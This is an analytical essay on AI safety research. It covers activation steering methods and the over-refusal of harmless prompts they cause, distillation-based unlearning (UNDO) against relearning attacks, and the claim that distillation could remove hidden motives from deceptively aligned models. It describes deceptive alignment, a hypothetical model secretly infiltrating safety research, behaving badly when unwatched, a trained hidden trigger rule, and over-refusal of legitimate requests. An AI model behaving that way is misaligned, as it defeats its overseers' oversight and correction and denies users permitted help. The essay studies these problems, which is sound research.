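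Most rival methods are designed to replace CAST's all-or-nothing switch with finer control. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a steering term that stays close to zero for harmless prompts, so it needs no separate switch. According to *GAPS* (2026), once a gate opens, methods of this kind push every neuron, including those unrelated to the behaviour. *GAPS* steers only the neurons whose current values look more like the unwanted behaviour than the wanted one. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) changes the weights instead and uses CAST as a baseline.

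*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports mixed results for CAST in reducing toxic text. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST often failed to activate, so toxicity hardly fell, though the model's general abilities did not suffer. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it reduced both general knowledge and fluency. It did better on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, perhaps because larger models represent the condition more clearly. The paper promotes a competing method, whose developers had less reason to tune CAST carefully than their own.

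*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar problem with a different kind of gate. It steered models towards declining to answer and used a trained probe to decide which questions to steer on. The gate passed if it kept at least 80% of the benefit of steering and no more than half of the harm. In Qwen it kept 84% of the benefit and 29% of the harm. In Llama it kept only 65% of the benefit, and loosening the threshold enough to keep 91% also kept 63% of the harm. It failed in Gemma too, but the harm there was about five questions out of 644, too few to show much. CAST uses another kind of detector, so these numbers do not apply to it, but it faces the same trade-off whenever the two groups of prompts overlap.

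In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that the original paper lacked. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that it had answered and tried to fix these failures with CAST, ordinary steering and two newer methods, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. For each prompt, they also generated 19 harmful variants and 10 similar harmless prompts, five that copied its structure and five that reused its key words in an innocent context.

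Canesse and colleagues found that methods that blocked the harmful variants well could also refuse many similar but harmless prompts, even when general-knowledge scores on MMLU barely changed. Their main finding covers the four methods together and does not single out CAST, but Lee's team could not have noticed this failure because their harmless prompts seldom resembled the harmful ones. A chatbot that refuses 2% of general requests may refuse far more from a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder.

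## What did he find about unlearning, and what does he conclude from it?

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without steering. Unlearning is meant to train dangerous knowledge out of the weights, but a few steps of fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back with most unlearning methods. Researchers call this relearning. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

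Lee and his co-authors looked for a remedy in distillation, where one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next. A student instead learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Lee and colleagues trained their students to reduce the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities:

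KL = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

P(t) is the teacher's probability for token t and Q(t) is the student's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives them 80% and 20% while the student gives them 50% each. The divergence is about 0.19, and it falls to zero once the student also gives 80% and 20%.

### Same outputs, different weights

Many unlearning methods push a model away from unwanted answers without showing it how a model that never had the knowledge would respond, which might explain why they fail. To test this, the team supplied an ideal target, which they called an oracle: a model trained only on wanted data. If matching the right outputs were enough, a model that copied the oracle should relearn the unwanted knowledge as slowly as the oracle learns it.

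They tried this on two tasks, using small models built like Google's Gemma 2. A 100-million-parameter model had to keep English and lose Korean. A 300-million-parameter model had to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. Each task compared three models:

| Model | Starting weights | Training | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | Wanted data only | Slow |
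| Reference student | A model trained on wanted and unwanted data | Copying the oracle | Fast |
| Fresh student | Random | Copying the oracle | Slow |

Both students closely matched the oracle's outputs. The team then attacked all three models by fine-tuning them on the unwanted material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result at each checkpoint. The reference student recovered the unwanted skill quickly, while the fresh student took about as long as the oracle.

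You therefore can't tell from a model's outputs how easily someone could bring a capability back. The reference student had stopped producing Korean, but its weights still held most of what it needed to produce the language. Robust removal in this sense doesn't prevent relearning, but it means an attacker has to teach the skill more or less from the beginning. In the forum discussion after the paper, the team noted that even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% under this attack.

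### From the oracle to UNDO

Developers rarely have an oracle, and one who did could release it directly. Lee and colleagues instead took a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning and distilled it into a student that started with random weights. They tried three unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the model's error on unwanted text, MaxEnt makes its predictions on that text as uncertain as possible, and RMU disrupts its internal representations of the text.

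MaxEnt worked well on language. It raised the error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 a model would score by giving equal probability to all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. The error on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, though accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 88% to 80%.

Distilling an unlearned model into a student made the unlearning harder to reverse, and in some cases the student was nearly as robust as a model trained without the unwanted data. Distillation worked badly when the initial unlearning was poor. RMU, for example, struggled to separate the arithmetic skills, and students of RMU-trained teachers relearned multiplication quickly. If a teacher's probabilities still contain traces of a skill, the student can learn from them.

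Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the team also developed a cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It has three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
2. Copy the result and damage the copy's weights.
3. Distil the undamaged model into the damaged copy, until the copy recovers 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or has gone once through the pretraining data.

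The formula for the damage is:

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here θ stands for the weights and N for random numbers like those developers use to start a new model. α controls how much the old weights shrink, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a random number of 0.5 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. In the team's tests, α mattered much more than β, which suggests that the effect comes mostly from shrinking the old weights.

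More damage makes the model more robust but also takes longer to repair. The team scored robustness from 0, for ordinary unlearning, to 1, for a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. For example, if an attack brought the ordinarily unlearned model back to 80% accuracy and the retrained model to 50%, an UNDO model that came back to 65% would score 0.5. On the language task, robustness rose roughly in line with compute. At α = 0.6, repairing the model took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic.

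At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels. The compute figure may be too low, because the team counted training steps. Each distillation step also involves running the teacher, which adds roughly a third to the compute if teacher and student are the same size. That would halve the saving at 60% and eliminate it at 80%.

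### Hazardous knowledge

Korean and multiplication are convenient test cases because they are easy to tell apart from English and addition. For a more realistic test, the team applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters. They used the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

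UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, whether the team had started with MaxEnt or RMU. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by an average of 4.88 points. Some rival methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had on the small tasks.

The team had used a much weaker setting, α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. Stronger settings damaged the model much more. Its MMLU score was 55% originally and 49% after repair at α = 0.25, but only 37% at α = 0.35. At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked on the small tasks, it scored 25%, the same as guessing.

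Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google trained it on, and expect a company with the original data and more compute to do better. Their prediction is plausible, but the experiment does not show it. The strongest results come from models of 100 and 300 million parameters.

### The argument of the essay

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee goes well beyond these results. He thinks of safety as layers of defence, such as monitoring and alignment training, that together bring the average risk close to zero. Most layers are meant to stop a model from using abilities it has. Unlearning appeals to him because nobody can draw out an ability that the model lacks. A developer could then argue that a model is safe because it can't do a particular kind of harm, even if its goals are only approximately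 right.

His example is a model that secretly wants to infiltrate AI safety research. If it doesn't know where researchers hold their discussions or what their tests look like, it can do less damage. It might work some of this out, but Lee expects people to notice it doing so more easily, provided that models still reason in readable language.

When the team presented the paper on the forum, it raised the objection that a capable model might rederive whatever it had unlearned, or look it up with tools. It answered that some details, such as the security arrangements of a particular data centre, are hard to derive, and that there may be a period when models are dangerous but can't yet fill the gaps. This answer is better for specific facts than for general skills, because a model that is good at chemistry and has access to a library will soon relearn most of the chemistry it lost.

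Lee's central claim is that removing a capability from a network should take more work the more of the network's structure has to change. He argues that networks learn weights that help with prediction, and that the same weights support many behaviours at once rather than being organised by capability. He compares them loosely to sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything in a dataset that bears on a question. Removing one capability then means rebuilding much of the summary. Most unlearning methods hardly change the weights, so an attacker only has to reconnect what is still there. Lee writes that existing methods do not achieve robust unlearning after training, at least not with little effort, and adds, "I suspect that no method will".

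The oracle experiment supports part of this by showing that even ideal outputs are not enough, so better output targets can't solve the problem. It doesn't rule out methods that need little compute and work directly on the weights or activations. Lee admits that he has no formal argument that unlearning must leave the old structure in place. He also says that robust removal requires enough damage, but that the capability may survive even then.

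One critic on the forum found UNDO's results disappointing because even half of the possible robustness took about 30% of the compute needed for retraining. He guessed that adding noise to the right weights could give near-perfect robustness with 1% of that compute. The team agreed that targeted damage was promising and suggested that it would work best on narrow capabilities. Factual recall often depends on a few parts of a network, but deception probably combines many skills that also have harmless uses. The team's position is more moderate than the essay's, and probably better.

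Some later papers also claim robust unlearning without rebuilding the model. *SHRED* (2026) trains a model on an edited version of its own predictions. Brief fine-tuning on the forgotten material then raised the model's score for that knowledge by 0.15, compared with 0.67 for RMU and 0.05 for the model used as the ideal. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) removes visual knowledge from models that handle images and text. An attack using 20% of the forgotten data raised accuracy on that data only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

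These results are weak evidence against the flat claim that "no method will". Both methods target particular items of knowledge, which should be easier to remove than a language, and a method that withstands one attack can fail against another. Lee and colleagues found that RepNoise, a rival method, held up against some of their attacks but did much worse when the attacker slightly shrank the weights before fine-tuning. To refute Lee, someone would have to show a method that uses little compute, removes a broad skill and survives a similarly wide range of attacks.

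### Is distillation the right moment?

If robust removal is expensive, Lee advises companies to do it when they are paying for something similar anyway. AI companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Applying unlearning to the large model before distilling it would add little to the cost, and he calls this a rare case where economic incentives align with safety.

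How little compute distillation needs depends on the company. In the team's tests, full distillation took about as much compute as training on filtered data, which surprised both the team and a critic who had expected something nearer 10%. The team suggested that they had trained their original models too briefly, which made retraining seem to need little compute, or had used a poor setting for distillation. Also, only the student benefits, because the large teacher still has the dangerous capability in its weights and the company has to keep guarding it.

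The forum critics also doubted that unlearning before distillation adds much to data filtering, which removes unwanted text before training. The team answered that filtering requires labels for the whole dataset, while unlearning needs only a small sample. But as a critic pointed out, a developer could train a classifier on the same small sample and use it to label the rest. The team also argued, more convincingly it seems, that dangerous abilities can come from combinations of harmless texts, and that a developer can test an unlearned model before paying to distil it but can see a filter's effects only after training.

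The team's unpublished trials suggest that both approaches have trouble when wanted and unwanted material are similar. In one trial on simple children's stories, they removed the unwanted stories from the distillation data but left the teacher unchanged. The student still learned the unwanted skill from the teacher's probabilities on the remaining stories. In another trial, they made a teacher unlearn stories about trees before distilling it, but its student was still vulnerable to relearning. The team says filtering the original training data would have avoided this. Dangerous biology has more in common with ordinary biology than Korean has with English, so these failures matter more for Lee's proposal than their small scale suggests.

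### Building models for removal

Lee also suggests preparing for removal before training starts. In gradient routing, which three of his co-authors helped create in 2024, developers set aside some of a model's parameters for material they may want to remove. During training, they block the updates that this material would make to the rest of the network. Afterwards they can delete the reserved parameters, which should remove much of the unwanted knowledge.

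Lee is particularly enthusiastic about a newer version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports tests of SGTM on an artificial two-language task and on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In these tests, SGTM balanced keeping and removing knowledge better than either data filtering or earlier gradient routing. It also worked well when some labels were wrong, and fine-tuning did not easily undo the removal.

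SGTM takes more compute than ordinary training, and Lee notes that developers must decide in advance what they might want to remove. It is therefore poorly suited to dangers discovered after release, for which UNDO would be more useful. Still, SGTM's results fit his view that removing capabilities is difficult because ordinary training mixes them together.

### Could distillation remove hidden motives?

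The essay's most ambitious idea concerns deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well while hiding aims its developers would reject. Lee suggests that distilling such a model into a fresh student would give "a higher chance" of a genuinely aligned model, because the student would learn "what the teacher is pretending to be, not what it actually is".

He calls his explanation speculative. He reasons that networks mostly fill in the space between their training examples. If a deceptive teacher's outputs show only safe behaviour, a fresh student builds its structure from safe behaviour alone. The teacher's hidden bad behaviour may lie outside the space between those examples, and the student would not inherit any structure that leads there.

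He cites subliminal learning as support. Alex Cloud, one of his mentors on the unlearning paper, discovered this effect with other researchers. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those sequences. The student came to prefer owls too, though owls never appeared in the data. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but largely failed to transfer otherwise.

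A simplified calculation shows why a shared start helps. If the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ, its outputs differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference in outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The dot product of this direction with δ is |Jδ|², which is never negative, so copying the teacher on any data moves the student towards it, or at least not away. When the two models start from unrelated weights, δ is large and the argument no longer applies.

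*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more concrete explanation, in which the student learns something like a steering vector for the trait. This vector is partly specific to each model, so it transfers less reliably to a different one.

Later work shows that transmission can succeed when the starting weights differ, so Lee's conclusion that it fails is too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed preferences for animals between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though the effect was usually weaker. In their tests with number sequences on small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model showed a stronger preference than any comparable control, compared with 19% when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed.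 The typical gains were 35.3 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap between model families. After training on numbers generated by a Qwen model that preferred cats, another Qwen model named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few percent.

Another result from Tang and colleagues fits Lee's proposal less well. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, as they do in UNDO, sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. But these teachers openly preferred an animal, and much of the effect came from the probabilities they gave to animal names. When the researchers left those names out of the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from a Pythia model to a larger one. The students may mostly have been copying a visible preference, whereas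 Lee's proposal concerns traits that the teacher's outputs do not show.

Capabilities may transfer between models less easily than preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. This agrees with Lee, but the result comes from a single pair of models.

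The same study gives reason for caution about UNDO. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students from the same base model learned this hidden rule from number sequences alone and followed it in 23.5% of cases. UNDO's student is a damaged copy of its teacher, and in the Gemma test it kept three-quarters of every weight. Starting from this copy saves compute but loses some of whatever protection unrelated starting weights provide. A student with fully random weights would be safer against hidden motives.

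Even then, Lee's argument holds only if the teacher behaves well throughout the distillation data. A deceptive model might behave badly only when it detects that nobody is watching. If the data includes such situations, the student could learn the bad behaviour. If it doesn't, the data doesn't determine how the student will act in them.

The team was more cautious on the forum than Lee is in the essay. They said their results weakly suggest that good behaviour would survive distillation, but that it was unclear whether a model's underlying goals would too. They also worried that new misalignment could develop during the reinforcement learning that often follows. None of their experiments involved a model with hidden goals, so the idea remains a hypothesis.
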